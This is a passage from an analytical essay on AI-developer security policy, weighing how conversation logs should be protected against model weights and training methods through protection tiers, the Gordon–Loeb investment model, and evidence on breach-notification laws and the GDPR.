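American and European customers presumably upload comparable material to American services. Spies want such material. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracked stole a drone company's software development kit and spent several days working out the product's design and suppliers. Criminals have a motive too. ShinyHunters affiliates who broke into one software provider took data belonging to about 200 of its business customers, and breaking into an AI service with thousands of such customers could likewise give criminals data from many companies at once.

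Stealing user data is espionage, which is a different harm from proliferation. The distinction matters for choosing defences, since a stolen merger plan helps nobody build a model. But the safety rationale covers any theft that could harm the public. Stolen credentials for a hospital or an electricity network, for example, could endanger people without any AI. User data can therefore matter for safety even if it ranks low for proliferation.

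Some business files could also contribute directly to proliferation. When engineers at an AI company ask a model to fix their training code, they put training methods into the conversation log. In one case Anthropic described, an employee of a Chinese technology company gave DeepSeek's service the full specifications of their employer's flagship AI programme. And if someone pastes in a credential that gives access to a developer's model weights, a thief who obtains the transcript could use the credential to steal the model.

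### Ranking user data by content

The following order ranks four kinds of user data by proliferation hazard. It is a judgement, and the top two could change places.

| Rank | Content | Who could use it to gain dangerous AI capabilities | What limits the hazard | Does the original assumption fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bulk model outputs, especially with full reasoning | Rival developers and states that can train models | They can buy many similar outputs, though less easily than before | No |
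| 2 | Flagged conversations | Anyone looking for a harmful answer or a way past safeguards | They are few, and developers can fix the weaknesses they reveal | No |
| 3 | Business files | Rival developers, if the files contain training methods or a route to the weights | Most files have nothing to do with AI | Mostly, but theft can still endanger the public through espionage or sabotage |
| 4 | Ordinary chats | Almost nobody, in small numbers | Everyday subjects | Yes |

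Bulk outputs rank first here because they can improve a whole model, which its developer may then release to everyone. Someone who worries mainly about small groups would rank flagged conversations first, since using them takes no computing power.

Bulk outputs are often just ordinary chats in large quantities. A thousand conversations about rent and recipes are useless for distillation, but a hundred million from the same service might be useful once the thief had picked out the ones containing code and reasoning. The original assumption therefore holds for a break-in to one user's account, or even a few thousand accounts, but not for the theft of a developer's whole log store, which could hold far more exchanges than any of the campaigns reported in 2026 involved.

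## How can three rankings become one set of protection tiers?

Engineers who build a developer's storage systems need to know which controls to put on each one, and they can't work that out from three conflicting rankings. Developers usually solve this with a set of protection tiers, each with its own controls. They have published a good deal about the tiers they use for models but much less about where user data fits.

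### User data in the developers' frameworks

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework classes customer data as a "critical asset", along with model weights and training data, and covers them all with a single security and privacy programme. Most of the specific measures protect models. Unreleased weights get encryption, multi-party approval and detailed access logs, and staff can reach a model's parameters only through interfaces that limit how fast data can leave. Staff screening and penetration tests apply more widely, but no listed measure is specific to customer data. This is weak evidence about how OpenAI guards conversations, because OpenAI describes the list as incomplete and the framework is about severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people.

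OpenAI's certifications are more relevant to user data. The company aligns the programme with four international standards: ISO 27001 for information security, ISO 27017 for cloud services, ISO 27018 for personal data that cloud companies process for customers, and ISO 27701 for privacy. It also has SOC 2 Type II audits, in which outside auditors test whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. But under ISO 27001, a company assesses its own risks and chooses controls to match, so a certificate doesn't correspond to any of RAND's Security Levels. A company could hold one while defending its logs against criminals but not against states.

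Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no tier for user data. It is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, and its security goals mainly concern the theft or modification of model weights. Anthropic deals with other legal obligations in separate documents. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4, but it doesn't promise to do so alone. The policy once required protection against distillation even for less capable models, but Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024 because those models were not capable enough to be dangerous.

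Anthropic's more detailed documents don't settle the matter. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a security standard meant to stop people from obtaining weights. Anthropic (2026) lists controls planned for that standard, including several clearance levels for staff, a data classification system, and separate compartments for different types of asset. It names training techniques as something these controls protect, but doesn't mention which clearance an employee needs to open a conversation log. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* treats user data as something the company might want to keep. By April 2026, Anthropic staff had written an internal report on how different retention rules could improve the company's safeguards against misuse.

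Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also focuses on model capabilities, tracking those that could threaten national security or public safety. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, policies like these set the security level by the risk a model poses. A scale based on model risk doesn't cover a database of conversations.

### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer would need to build now to be able to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which came out in March. The standard protects "covered models", which are those a company decides need SL5, along with research and software that could help an adversary build something comparable. Its critical assets also include inputs an attacker could use to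 poison a model and outputs someone could use for distillation.

The list mostly doesn't cover user data, even though a conversation log consists of inputs and outputs. The SL5 network has no connection to the outside world and no public-facing systems, so a consumer chatbot would have to run somewhere else, and its logs would be there too. The draft is mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, and the outputs it protects are those that researchers and AI agents produce inside the network.

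The draft also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to covered models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is for ordinary company access and SenL-5 for people with custody of weights. Everyone fills in a long background form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and people at the top two levels also have interviews, which raises questions about employees' own privacy. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

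By those two criteria, an engineer who can search every conversation log but can't reach a covered model would have a low level, even though few people at the company could do more harm to its users. A separate document defines the levels in detail. On Hacker News, luiscosio, presumably the draft's co-author Luis Cosio, explained that the scheme also labels assets, such as weights, training data and test sets, and that each label comes with rules on access and monitoring. The examples didn't include customer data, but the comment may not have covered the whole scheme.

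### Two regimes, as far as anyone outside can tell

The published documents suggest that safety frameworks set the protection for weights, while privacy law, certifications and customer contracts set it for user data. OpenAI covers both in one programme, but its detailed public commitments are about models.

Nobody outside these companies can tell whether the controls themselves are separate. None of the frameworks discussed here states which tier conversation logs are in, how many employees can open them, or what kind of attacker their storage should withstand. Companies usually show SOC 2 reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, which is a fair reason, but the redactions also prevent users from checking.

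Having two regimes is sensible for assets that clearly belong to one of them but risky for assets that could belong to both. A team that guards covered models may think the log store is the privacy team's job, and the privacy team may never ask whether someone could train a model on the logs. With a single set of tiers, somebody would have to consider each asset under both regimes, but the developer would then need a rule for merging the three rankings.

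### Majority vote

The simplest rule is to compare the assets two at a time and favor whichever ranks higher under at least two of the three rationales. The orders given earlier were weights, methods, user data for safety; methods, user data, weights for commerce; and user data, weights, methods for privacy.

| Comparison | Safety | Commerce | Privacy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W against T | W | T | W | W, by 2 to 1 |
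| T against U | T | T | U | T, by 2 to 1 |
| U against W | W | U | U | U, by 2 to 1 |

In a majority vote between each pair of assets, weights beat methods, methods beat user data, and user data beats weights. No asset comes first, so the vote produces no tiers. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Such cycles are fairly unusual, because three rationales can rank three assets in 216 ways and only 12 of them, including this one, produce a cycle.

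A committee might try to resolve the cycle by voting on two assets at a time and dropping the loser. If it starts with W against T, W wins that vote but then loses to U. If it starts with T against U, the final winner is W, and if it starts with U against W, the final winner is T. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses which asset gets the best protection. Awarding points for first, second and third place doesn't help either, because each asset is ranked first once, second once and third once, so all three tie.

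The cycle disappears if weights keep their commercial value for longer, which makes the commercial order methods, weights, user data. Weights then beat user data by 2 to 1. Weights still beat methods, and methods still beat user data, so the combined order is weights, methods, user data, the same as the safety order.

The developer can now rank its assets, but this outcome is worse than the cycle. User data fell to last place because of a change in how quickly rivals catch up, which has nothing to do with the tenant or the landlord. Only one of the three rankings reflected their legal rights, and the two based on the company's other concerns outweighed it. Last place isn't unlawful in itself, but majority voting doesn't stop the company from making the bottom tier too weak to comply with the GDPR.

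### Highest tier wins

A second rule gives each asset the highest tier it receives under any rationale. It adapts *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), published in 2004 by NIST, the US government's standards institute. Federal agencies rate each type of information as low, moderate or high according to the harm that a loss of confidentiality (someone reads it), integrity (someone alters it) or availability (nobody can use it) would cause. This includes harm to individuals, such as the loss of any privacy they are entitled to by law.

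A computer system that holds several types of information takes the highest rating among them for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which NIST calls the "high water mark". In one of NIST's examples, a purchasing system holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, and routine paperwork, rated low for all three. The system therefore gets the same ratings as the contract information. This makes sense because an intruder who gets into a shared system may reach everything in it.

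NIST keeps the three ratings separate. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* takes the highest of the three as the system's overall risk, so a system rated low, high and low is high risk overall. A companion federal standard from 2006 does the same. Suppose a developer used the same method, but scored the three rationales from 1 to 3 instead of rating NIST's three security objectives. The scores below are illustrative.

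| Asset | Safety | Commerce | Privacy | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (W) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Training methods (T) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| User data (U) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Under this rule, unlike under majority voting, low scores on other rationales can't override a legal duty, so user data reaches the top tier on privacy alone. But all three assets are now in tier 3, so the tiers no longer distinguish between them. A finer scale wouldn't help, because each asset gets the top score from at least one rationale, which is enough to put it in the top tier. The rule still separates all three from an asset such as a draft press release that scores 1 on everything.

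Protecting all three assets the same way would be expensive, and some of the controls would not work for every asset. Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware cap on how fast data can leave the sealed area that holds the weights, so that even an undetected thief would need an impractically long time to copy them. At an assumed cap of 100 kilobytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 230 days, but copying the 90 million memory entries in the earlier example, at 200 bytes each, would take only about two days.

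A popular chatbot couldn't operate behind such a cap. At the exchange size assumed earlier, ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 would come to about 240 megabytes a second. A cap loose enough for that traffic would let a thief copy out the two-terabyte model in under two and a half hours, or in about ten days if the company split the traffic evenly across 100 sites. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that other cases need different controls.

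A developer that put all three assets in one tier would therefore have to exempt user data from the cap or weaken the cap for everything. An exemption would mean treating the assets differently despite the single tier, and a weaker cap would give up the best protection the weights have.

### Weighted scores

A third rule is to weight each score by the importance of its rationale and add the results. An asset's total is then *a* × safety + *b* × commerce + *c* × privacy, where the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. With the same scores as before, four sets of weights give these totals.

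| Weighting (safety, commerce, privacy) | W | T | U | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | W, then T and U tied |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 2.90 | 2.20 | 1.50 | W, T, U |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 2.25 | W, U, T |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 2.30 | 1.45 | 2.55 | U, W, T |

The order depends on the weighting, so the totals are less objective than they look. User data ranks above training methods once privacy counts for more than a third of the weighting. User data ranks above model weights only if *c* is greater than 2*a* + *b*, which means privacy must count for more than half, and for more still if safety counts for anything. Training methods can never rank first alone, because model weights score at least as high on every rationale. A manager who knows the scores can choose the order first and then find a weighting to justify it.

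The scores are also hard to compare. A 3 for safety might mean a risk of thousands of deaths, and a 3 for privacy might mean that millions of people have their data exposed, with disastrous results for a few. Adding the two scores assumes that a point of one is worth a fixed amount of the other. If the safety team scored model weights at 10 to reflect the worst case, they would rank first under every weighting in the table.

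The more serious problem arises when a company uses the totals to choose between plans. Suppose it rates each plan from 1 to 3 on how well it serves each rationale, and a 1 for privacy means that the log store falls below the standard in Article 32. Plan A scores 2 for safety, 2 for commerce and 3 for privacy. Plan B moves engineers from the log store to protecting model weights, and scores 3, 2 and 1. If safety counts for 0.60 of the total, commerce for 0.30 and privacy for 0.10, Plan A totals 2.1 and Plan B totals 2.5. The company would choose the plan that breaks the law, because the lower privacy score takes only 0.2 points off the total while the higher safety score adds 0.6.

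Raising the weight on privacy makes a plan that breaches privacy law less likely to score highest but doesn't prevent it, since a large enough gain elsewhere can still make up for the breach. It is better to reject every plan that falls below the legal minimum and score only the rest. Weighted scores are reasonable for that second step because the company is free to make its own trade-offs among lawful plans. But the first step means judging privacy on its own rather than merging the three scores.

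### Separate labels

The fourth rule keeps the scores separate. Each asset has one label per rationale, and each label brings its own controls. Weights would carry the labels safety 3, commerce 3 and privacy 2, and user data would carry safety 1, commerce 2 and privacy 3. This is closer to FIPS 199 as NIST wrote it, with three ratings side by side. NIST (2004) described that set of ratings as the starting point for selecting controls, and the labels here serve the same purpose.

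| Asset | Controls for safety | Controls for commerce | Controls for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (W) | Cap on outgoing data, isolated hardware, two people to approve access | The same ones | Tests for memorised personal data |
| Training methods (T) | Access only for people who work on the project | Monitored code repositories, rules on what staff discuss elsewhere | Ordinary care with names in documents |
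| User data (U) | None for an ordinary chat, restricted storage for flagged ones | Security terms in suppliers' contracts | Scheduled deletion, a separate encryption key for each user, a record of every time staff open a conversation |

The controls differ because the assets leak in different ways. A cap on outgoing data does little to protect methods, which RAND notes can leak when the wrong person sees a screen. Deletion suits conversations because nobody can steal data the company no longer holds, but a developer needs to keep its weights to have a product. Using a separate key for each user helps with deletion as well as theft, because destroying a user's key also makes the copies of their data in old backups unreadable.

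Where two labels call for the same control at different strengths, the company applies the stronger version. If an internal analytics system held both source code and conversation logs, it would take the highest label for each rationale under NIST's rule for shared systems: safety 2, commerce 3 and privacy 3. The system would need both the monitoring required for the code and the deletion schedule required for the logs, which gives the company a good reason to store the code and logs separately.

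The main advantage of this rule is that a low label for one rationale can't cancel a high one for another. The controls for privacy 3 apply to the log store even if safety and commerce both score 1, so meeting the legal duty no longer depends on how fast model weights lose value or how much importance a manager gives each score. Labels can also differ within user data. A flagged conversation with a dangerous answer could move to safety 3 while the tenant's chat stays at safety 1. The log store as a whole might deserve safety 2 because of distillation, even if almost every conversation in it deserves 1.

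### What separate labels cost

Conversations are hard to label because they are unstructured data, meaning data without fixed fields. A billing database has a column for card numbers, but a chat about recipes can turn into one about an eating disorder. NIST published a draft guide in 2026 on finding and labelling sensitive information in unstructured data. The developer would need software to scan every conversation, and the software would miss some sensitive information. If it missed 5% of the 3.3 million high-risk memory entries in the earlier example, 165,000 entries would have weaker protection than they need. The developer would also have to justify the labelling itself, because it is a further use of personal data.

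A simpler approach is to rate the whole log store privacy 3 and label individual conversations only for safety, which the existing misuse filters already partly do. The recipes then get more protection than they need, but protecting what the farmer said about his depression doesn't depend on a classifier labeling it correctly.

Separate labels are also more complicated to run. Three labels with three levels each allow 27 combinations, while a single scale has three tiers. Most companies would use only a few of the combinations, but an engineer who sets up a new database still has to make three decisions instead of one. High labels slow busy teams down, which gives them a reason to choose low ones, so someone outside the team should set the privacy label. This could be a body like the executive council in Anthropic's plans from 2024, which checks the security programme against laws and contracts.

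The rule about applying the stronger version doesn't work when labels call for opposite things. Monitoring for misuse works better if the company keeps conversations for a while, whereas deleting them protects privacy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models that came with data retention. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* describes a proposed solution in which the data would stay on infrastructure that the customer owns and Anthropic's automated systems would monitor it there. Even so, a 30-day retention rule will probably remain for the most capable models. Customers raised this conflict themselves, but a company that labelled its logs for both rationales would notice it before its customers did.

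Finally, labels produce a list of controls with no order of priority, which is enough only for a company that can afford all of them. Any other company must still fund the legal minimum for user data, and it can't use the labels to decide what to buy next.

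## How should a fixed security budget be divided?

A developer that can't afford every control it wants can decide what to buy first by asking how much loss the next dollar would prevent. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) turned this idea into a model that researchers and companies still use. The model describes a company that can spend more to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan.

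| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| *z* | Extra money spent on protecting the asset, in millions of dollars | The company chooses it |
| *v* | Vulnerability: the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra | 0.1 |
| *a* | How well the spending works | 0.1 per $1 million |
| *L* | The loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks | Varies |

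The example assumes that somebody is certain to attack each asset, so *L* is simply the size of the loss.

Spending *z* million dollars cuts the chance of a breach from *v* to *v*/(*az* + 1). If *a* is 0.1, spending $10 million halves the chance, $20 million cuts it to a third of *v*, and $30 million cuts it to a quarter. Each extra million reduces the chance by less than the one before, and no amount of money brings it to zero. Gordon and Loeb's general formula raises *az* + 1 to a power of one or more, and this example uses one.

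The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, or *vL*/(*az* + 1). By calculus, spending one more dollar reduces it by *avL*/(*az* + 1)². Suppose one more dollar would prevent $5 of loss if spent on weights and $2 if spent on user data. The company should move money from user data to weights. As it does, the return on weights falls and the return on user data rises, and the company should stop when the two are equal. At that point, *avL*/(*az* + 1)² is the same for both assets. If *a* is also the same for both, (*az* + 1)² must be proportional to *vL*, so *az* + 1 is proportional to the square root of *vL*.

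The square root makes the split more even than the losses. If *vL* is four times as large for one asset as for another, *az* + 1 should be only twice as large. The rule has one exception, because spending can't be negative. An asset gets no money if the first dollar spent on it would prevent less loss than the last dollar spent on the other.

### Dividing $30 million

Suppose a developer has $30 million to divide between weights and user data. All the figures are invented. The two values of *az* + 1 must add up to 5, because the $30 million contributes 3 and the two 1s contribute 2.

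If the developer counts only its own losses, it might put them at $4 billion for weights and $1 billion for user data. Multiplying by the 10% chance of a breach gives expected losses of $400 million and $100 million. The square root of this 4-to-1 ratio is 2 to 1, so the 5 divides into 3.33 and 1.67. The developer would then spend $23.3 million on protecting weights and $6.7 million on protecting user data.

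The developer would get nearly the same answer by allocating the budget a million at a time. The first million would prevent about $36 million of expected loss on weights but only $9 million on user data, so roughly the first $10 million goes to weights. After that, another million would prevent the same loss on either asset, so the remaining $20 million is split, with $2 for weights for every $1 for user data.

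Now suppose privacy penalties raise the loss on user data to $4 billion. The two assets are then equally valuable and get $15 million each. But an extra $3 billion is close to the worst case under the GDPR. Past fines suggest an extra loss closer to $20 million for a leak affecting 10 million people, which would move only about $110,000 from weights to user data.

If the developer also counts harm to the public, the loss from stolen weights might be $100 billion. The expected loss before any spending is then $10 billion for weights and $400 million for user data, a ratio of 25 to 1. The square-root rule would set *az* + 1 to 4.17 for weights and 0.83 for user data, but *az* + 1 can't be less than 1, so the developer spends all $30 million on weights. The last dollar spent on weights prevents about $62 of expected loss, compared with the $40 that the first dollar on user data would have prevented.

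However, Article 32 of the GDPR requires the developer to protect user data adequately. If adequate measures cost $10 million, that leaves $20 million for weights.

| What the developer counts | Spending on weights | Spending on user data | Expected loss on weights | Expected loss on user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own losses | $23.3 million | $6.7 million | $120 million | $60 million |
| Its own losses, with high privacy penalties | $15 million | $15 million | $160 million | $160 million |
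| Public harm as well | $30 million | $0 | $2.5 billion | $400 million |
| Public harm, with a legal minimum for user data | $20 million | $10 million | $3.33 billion | $200 million |
| Public harm, with no limit on the budget | $306 million | $53 million | $316 million | $63 million |

The legal minimum halves the expected loss on user data but adds $833 million to the expected loss on weights, so the total rises by $633 million. This seems to be a serious argument against the legal minimum only if the budget stays at $30 million.

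Without that limit, the developer should keep spending on each asset until the last dollar prevents one dollar of loss. Setting *avL*/(*az* + 1)² equal to 1 gives *z* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*, which is about $306 million for weights and $53 million for user data. That is ten times the entire original budget for weights and five times the legal minimum for user data. A much smaller increase in the budget would also end the conflict. Under the rule, user data starts to receive money once the budget passes $40 million and receives $10 million when the budget is $100 million, at which point the legal minimum no longer affects how the budget is divided.

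The $30 million budget is too small even for a developer that ignores harm to the public. Counting only its own losses of $4 billion and $1 billion, the developer should spend about $53 million on weights and $22 million on user data. It might still stop at $30 million because good security engineers are hard to hire, strict controls slow down research, or managers don't believe the estimates. But if the law requires $10 million for user data, the developer could add $10 million to the budget instead of taking it from weights. That would keep spending on weights at $30 million and avoid the extra $833 million of expected loss.

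Gordon and Loeb showed that, under two broad families of formulas, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on security. For the formula used here, the limit is 25%. The 37% figure is a ceiling, although Maryland Smith Research (2026) describes it as a benchmark for executives, and a company that treated it as a target could waste a lot of money. In the example with public harm, the best spending is 3% of the expected loss for weights and 13% for user data. Spending 37% on weights would cost $3.7 billion, about twelve times the best amount. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, notes that other researchers have found formulas for which the best spending exceeds 37%.

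### Probabilities nobody knows

Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to estimate how likely an attack is or how likely it is to succeed. This matters for AI developers because few thefts of model weights are publicly known, and even the experts RAND consulted disagreed about the strongest attackers.

Because the rule uses a square root, some errors in estimating the chance of a loss have less effect on how the budget is divided. When the developer counts only its own losses, halving the estimated chance of losing the weights, from 10% to 5%, moves only $4 million to user data. When it counts public harm, the rule gives the weights the whole $30 million only if the chance of losing them is above 6.4%. At 0.9%, the rule would give user data $10 million even without a legal minimum. Nobody can confidently say whether the chance is nearer to 1% or 10%, so it is unclear whether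 the legal minimum harms the public in this example.

The example also assumes that spending protects both assets equally well, which is unlikely. Putting a password on an open database costs almost nothing, but defending weights against a state's best hackers may require new hardware. Suppose *a* is 0.4 for user data, so that the first $1 million cuts the chance of a breach by 29% instead of 9%. User data then gets about $1.4 million of the $30 million, even when weights carry $100 billion of public harm. A developer that cared only about total expected loss would still buy the cheapest privacy measures before it finished spending on weights.

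The asset that is easiest to steal should not always get the most money, because some assets are nearly impossible to protect. Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, *v* raised to the power *az* + 1, describes information that becomes extremely expensive to protect as its vulnerability approaches 100%. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, the company should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. They mention a planned sale of part of a business, which can leak through so many people that monitoring them all isn't worth the cost. Some training methods may be similar, since an engineer can give away the main idea in a conversation.

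Other vulnerable assets need less money because the first repairs are so effective. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a hypothetical manufacturer that buys protection $1 million at a time and stops when another million would prevent less than $1 million of expected loss. It spends $4 million to protect information worth $100 million if the initial chance of a breach is 60%, but only $3 million if the chance is 80%. The guide assumes that spending works best where vulnerability is highest, and by its formula the first $3 million cuts the 80% chance to about 1%. That assumption probably fits an unlocked database better than it fits an engineer's memory.

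### Controls that protect both assets

Gordon and Loeb did not model spending that protects several sets of information at once. The example treats every dollar spent protecting user data as a dollar taken from protecting model weights, but basic measures such as multifactor authentication protect both.

If half of the $10 million legal minimum pays for controls that also protect weights, the weights have $25 million of protection instead of $20 million. Their expected loss is then $2.86 billion, so the legal minimum adds $357 million to it instead of $833 million. If the whole $10 million protects both assets, the weights have their full $30 million of protection and the legal minimum adds nothing to their expected loss.

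The overlap depends on which security measures the developer already has. If it still lacks the basic ones, it can better protect both assets with the same money. Once it has them, the choice is harder, because the next controls for weights would do little for conversation logs, and vice versa. The example is therefore most realistic for companies that already have fairly good security.

Shared controls can also create a shared weakness. If one login system protects both assets, an intruder who defeats it may get both, so adding up two separate expected losses no longer describes the risk properly.

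### Losses that fall on other people

The $100 billion loss is outside the model's intended use. Gordon and Loeb excluded "national/public assets or other circumstances where a loss could be catastrophic" because they assumed the company is risk-neutral. A risk-neutral company is indifferent between losing $10 billion for certain and running a 10% chance of losing $100 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble if the larger loss were catastrophic, and that would be a reason to spend more on protecting weights than the model implies.

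The size of such a loss is also a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the loss were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the best amount to spend on protecting weights, with no budget limit, would rise from $306 million to $990 million. A safety team and a privacy team could agree on every technical fact and still produce very different budgets because they assumed different losses.

A company that wanted only to protect its own money would count only its share of the $100 billion loss from stolen weights. If that share were $4 billion, the public would bear the other $96 billion, which economists call an externality. If a leak of user data would also cost the company $4 billion, it would spend $15 million on protecting the weights and $15 million on protecting the data. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that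 externalities can make it rational for companies to spend less on security than would be best for society.

The legal minimum of $10 million has no effect on this company, which already spends more than that on user data. With a fixed budget, however, high privacy penalties lead it to move $8.3 million away from protecting weights. The expected loss from stolen weights, including the public's share, then rises from $3 billion to $4 billion. If the company can expand its budget, it spends $53 million on weights with or without the penalties, which only raise its spending on user data from $22 million to $53 million.

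In either case the company spends far less on weights than the $306 million that public harm would justify. Weakening privacy law would not close that gap, because removing the penalties would return only $8.3 million to weights under a fixed budget and nothing under a flexible one. Making the company liable for more of the harm from stolen weights, or setting a legal minimum for their protection, would address the problem directly.

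*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a theoretical study published by the Bank of Canada, supports both kinds of remedy. In its model, clients can't see how much a firm spends on security, and firms spend too little. A regulator can raise spending to the best level achievable when clients can't observe it, either by setting a minimum or by making firms bear losses that would otherwise fall on their clients. The study concerns firms and their clients, so it applies better to conversation logs than to weights, whose theft would mostly hurt people who never used the service.

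### Do privacy laws change what companies do?

The example assumes that companies respond to penalties as the model predicts. The longest record for testing this assumption comes from American laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches. California's took effect in 2003, and every other state had one by 2018. Because states adopted these laws at different times, researchers can compare how outcomes changed in states with a new law and in states without one, a method called difference-in-differences.

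In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, Murciano-Goroff (2019) measured how promptly 213,810 American companies updated their web server software between 2000 and 2018. The data came from the Internet Archive, which had saved the version numbers that web servers usually report. Companies that used older software were more likely to suffer a breach. California's breach disclosure law led companies based there to run software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer, which Murciano-Goroff calls a modest effect. The gain was about ten days on average and about a month at companies with the most popular websites.

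The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the law covered any business with Californian customers and so gave many companies in the comparison group a reason to improve too. But ten days is a small change, and updating a server is among the cheapest security improvements a company can make.

Studies disagree about whether breach notification laws reduce breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, compared states from 2005 to 2019 and found no fall in the number of breaches or records exposed, even for breaches by outside hackers or under laws that let people sue. Damage from identity theft was lower under the laws up to 2010, but not over the whole period. *Privacy breaches and the effect of customer notification*, in MIS Quarterly, also used the staggered dates of the laws but followed individual firms, and found significantly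 fewer breaches afterwards. The effect was stronger at firms that relied more on sensitive customer data. Firms covered by the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

Both comparisons have the same problem as Murciano-Goroff's, because a state's law protects its residents wherever the company is based. A national retailer had to comply with California's law long before its home state passed one. Breach counts are also hard to interpret. A disclosure law can raise the number of recorded breaches while the real number falls, which could hide some of the benefit that Vaaler and Greenwood looked for. The MIS Quarterly result is perhaps more relevant to AI services, which hold much sensitive data, but the two results disagree too sharply to support much confidence in either.

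Lawmakers expected disclosure to work partly by making companies fear losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, studied a large breach at an American retailer and found no evidence that its revenue fell. That is only one retailer, and people may forgive a shop more readily than a chatbot that leaked their conversations. But if customers do stay, the developer itself would lose less from a leak than the $1 billion in the example, so it has less reason to protect user data unless the law gives it one.

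Companies seem to respond more clearly when a law rewards a particular measure. Murciano-Goroff cites work by Miller and Tucker, who found that hospitals encrypted more data in states with breach-notification laws. Many of those laws exempt companies from notifying people if the lost data were encrypted. The GDPR has a similar exemption, so it may affect encryption more than it affects overall security spending.

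Spending before a breach also appears to achieve more than spending after one. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* summarises a study of 2,386 American hospitals over five years. Voluntary security investments were associated with fewer security failures and were more cost-effective than investments made in reaction to a breach. The link may not be causal, because well-run hospitals may be better at both planning and security. The finding still gives some reason to prefer duties that apply before anything goes wrong, such as those in Article 32, over penalties imposed years later.

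### Storing less after the GDPR

The best evidence on how European companies responded to the GDPR is about how much data they keep. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández et al., 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider for 2015 to 2021. Its sample contains 37,304 firms, about half of them European. It compares firms that used only European data centres with firms in the same industry that used only American ones and had stored or processed similar amounts of data before the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

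Two years later, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend. Demirer and colleagues used a model of how firms combine data and computing to estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data, or 28% for software firms. Because data make up a small part of most firms' expenses, total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

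This is a much larger response than a ten-day difference in server software. It also fits the Gordon–Loeb model, in which a company can reduce its expected loss by holding less data (a smaller *L*) as well as by guarding it better (a smaller chance of a breach). In the example with high privacy penalties, if the developer deleted enough data to cut its potential loss on user data by 26%, the best split would change from $15 million each to $16.9 million for weights and $13.1 million for user data. Deletion would therefore free $1.9 million for weights, minus the cost of deletion.

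The study is a limited guide to AI developers. It excludes multinational firms, and therefore companies like the leading developers. Demirer and colleagues couldn't see what the data were, so some of the reduction may have been in files of no interest to a thief. They also measured storage and computing rather than security, so a firm in their sample could have stored less data and guarded it just as badly.

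### Does compliance crowd out other security work?

Critics of security regulation argue that companies meet new rules by diverting staff from more useful work. Warren made this argument to a US House committee on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks (*Testimony of Pat Warren*, 2024). In a survey of large financial institutions, several said that their cybersecurity teams spent more than 70% of their time on regulatory compliance. The heads of security at those firms spent 30% to 50% of their time on it. Several banks had delayed new projects, including preparations for threats from AI and quantum computing, until they had dealt with regulators' findings.

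Much of the burden came from duplication. American banks have several regulators, and firms could reuse only 30% of the documents they prepared for one examination in another. Other banks kept their projects on schedule, but their staff worked exceptionally long hours and some left as a result.

Banks have an interest in describing regulation as burdensome, and the "several" firms may be the worst affected. The 70% also doesn't measure waste, since compliance work can include fixing real weaknesses that an examiner has found. Even so, the testimony shows how compliance can displace other security work even at companies with plenty of money, because hiring experienced staff is harder than increasing the budget.

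RSM's *Impact of the GDPR on Cyber Security Outcomes* (2020), produced for the British government, drew on 1,233 survey responses from staff and board members at British organisations. 36% of respondents said the GDPR had led to an excessive focus on data protection to the detriment of other aspects of cybersecurity, and 27% reported spending well beyond what was necessary. Among board members, 78% said their security briefings had become more about data protection than about cybersecurity in general.

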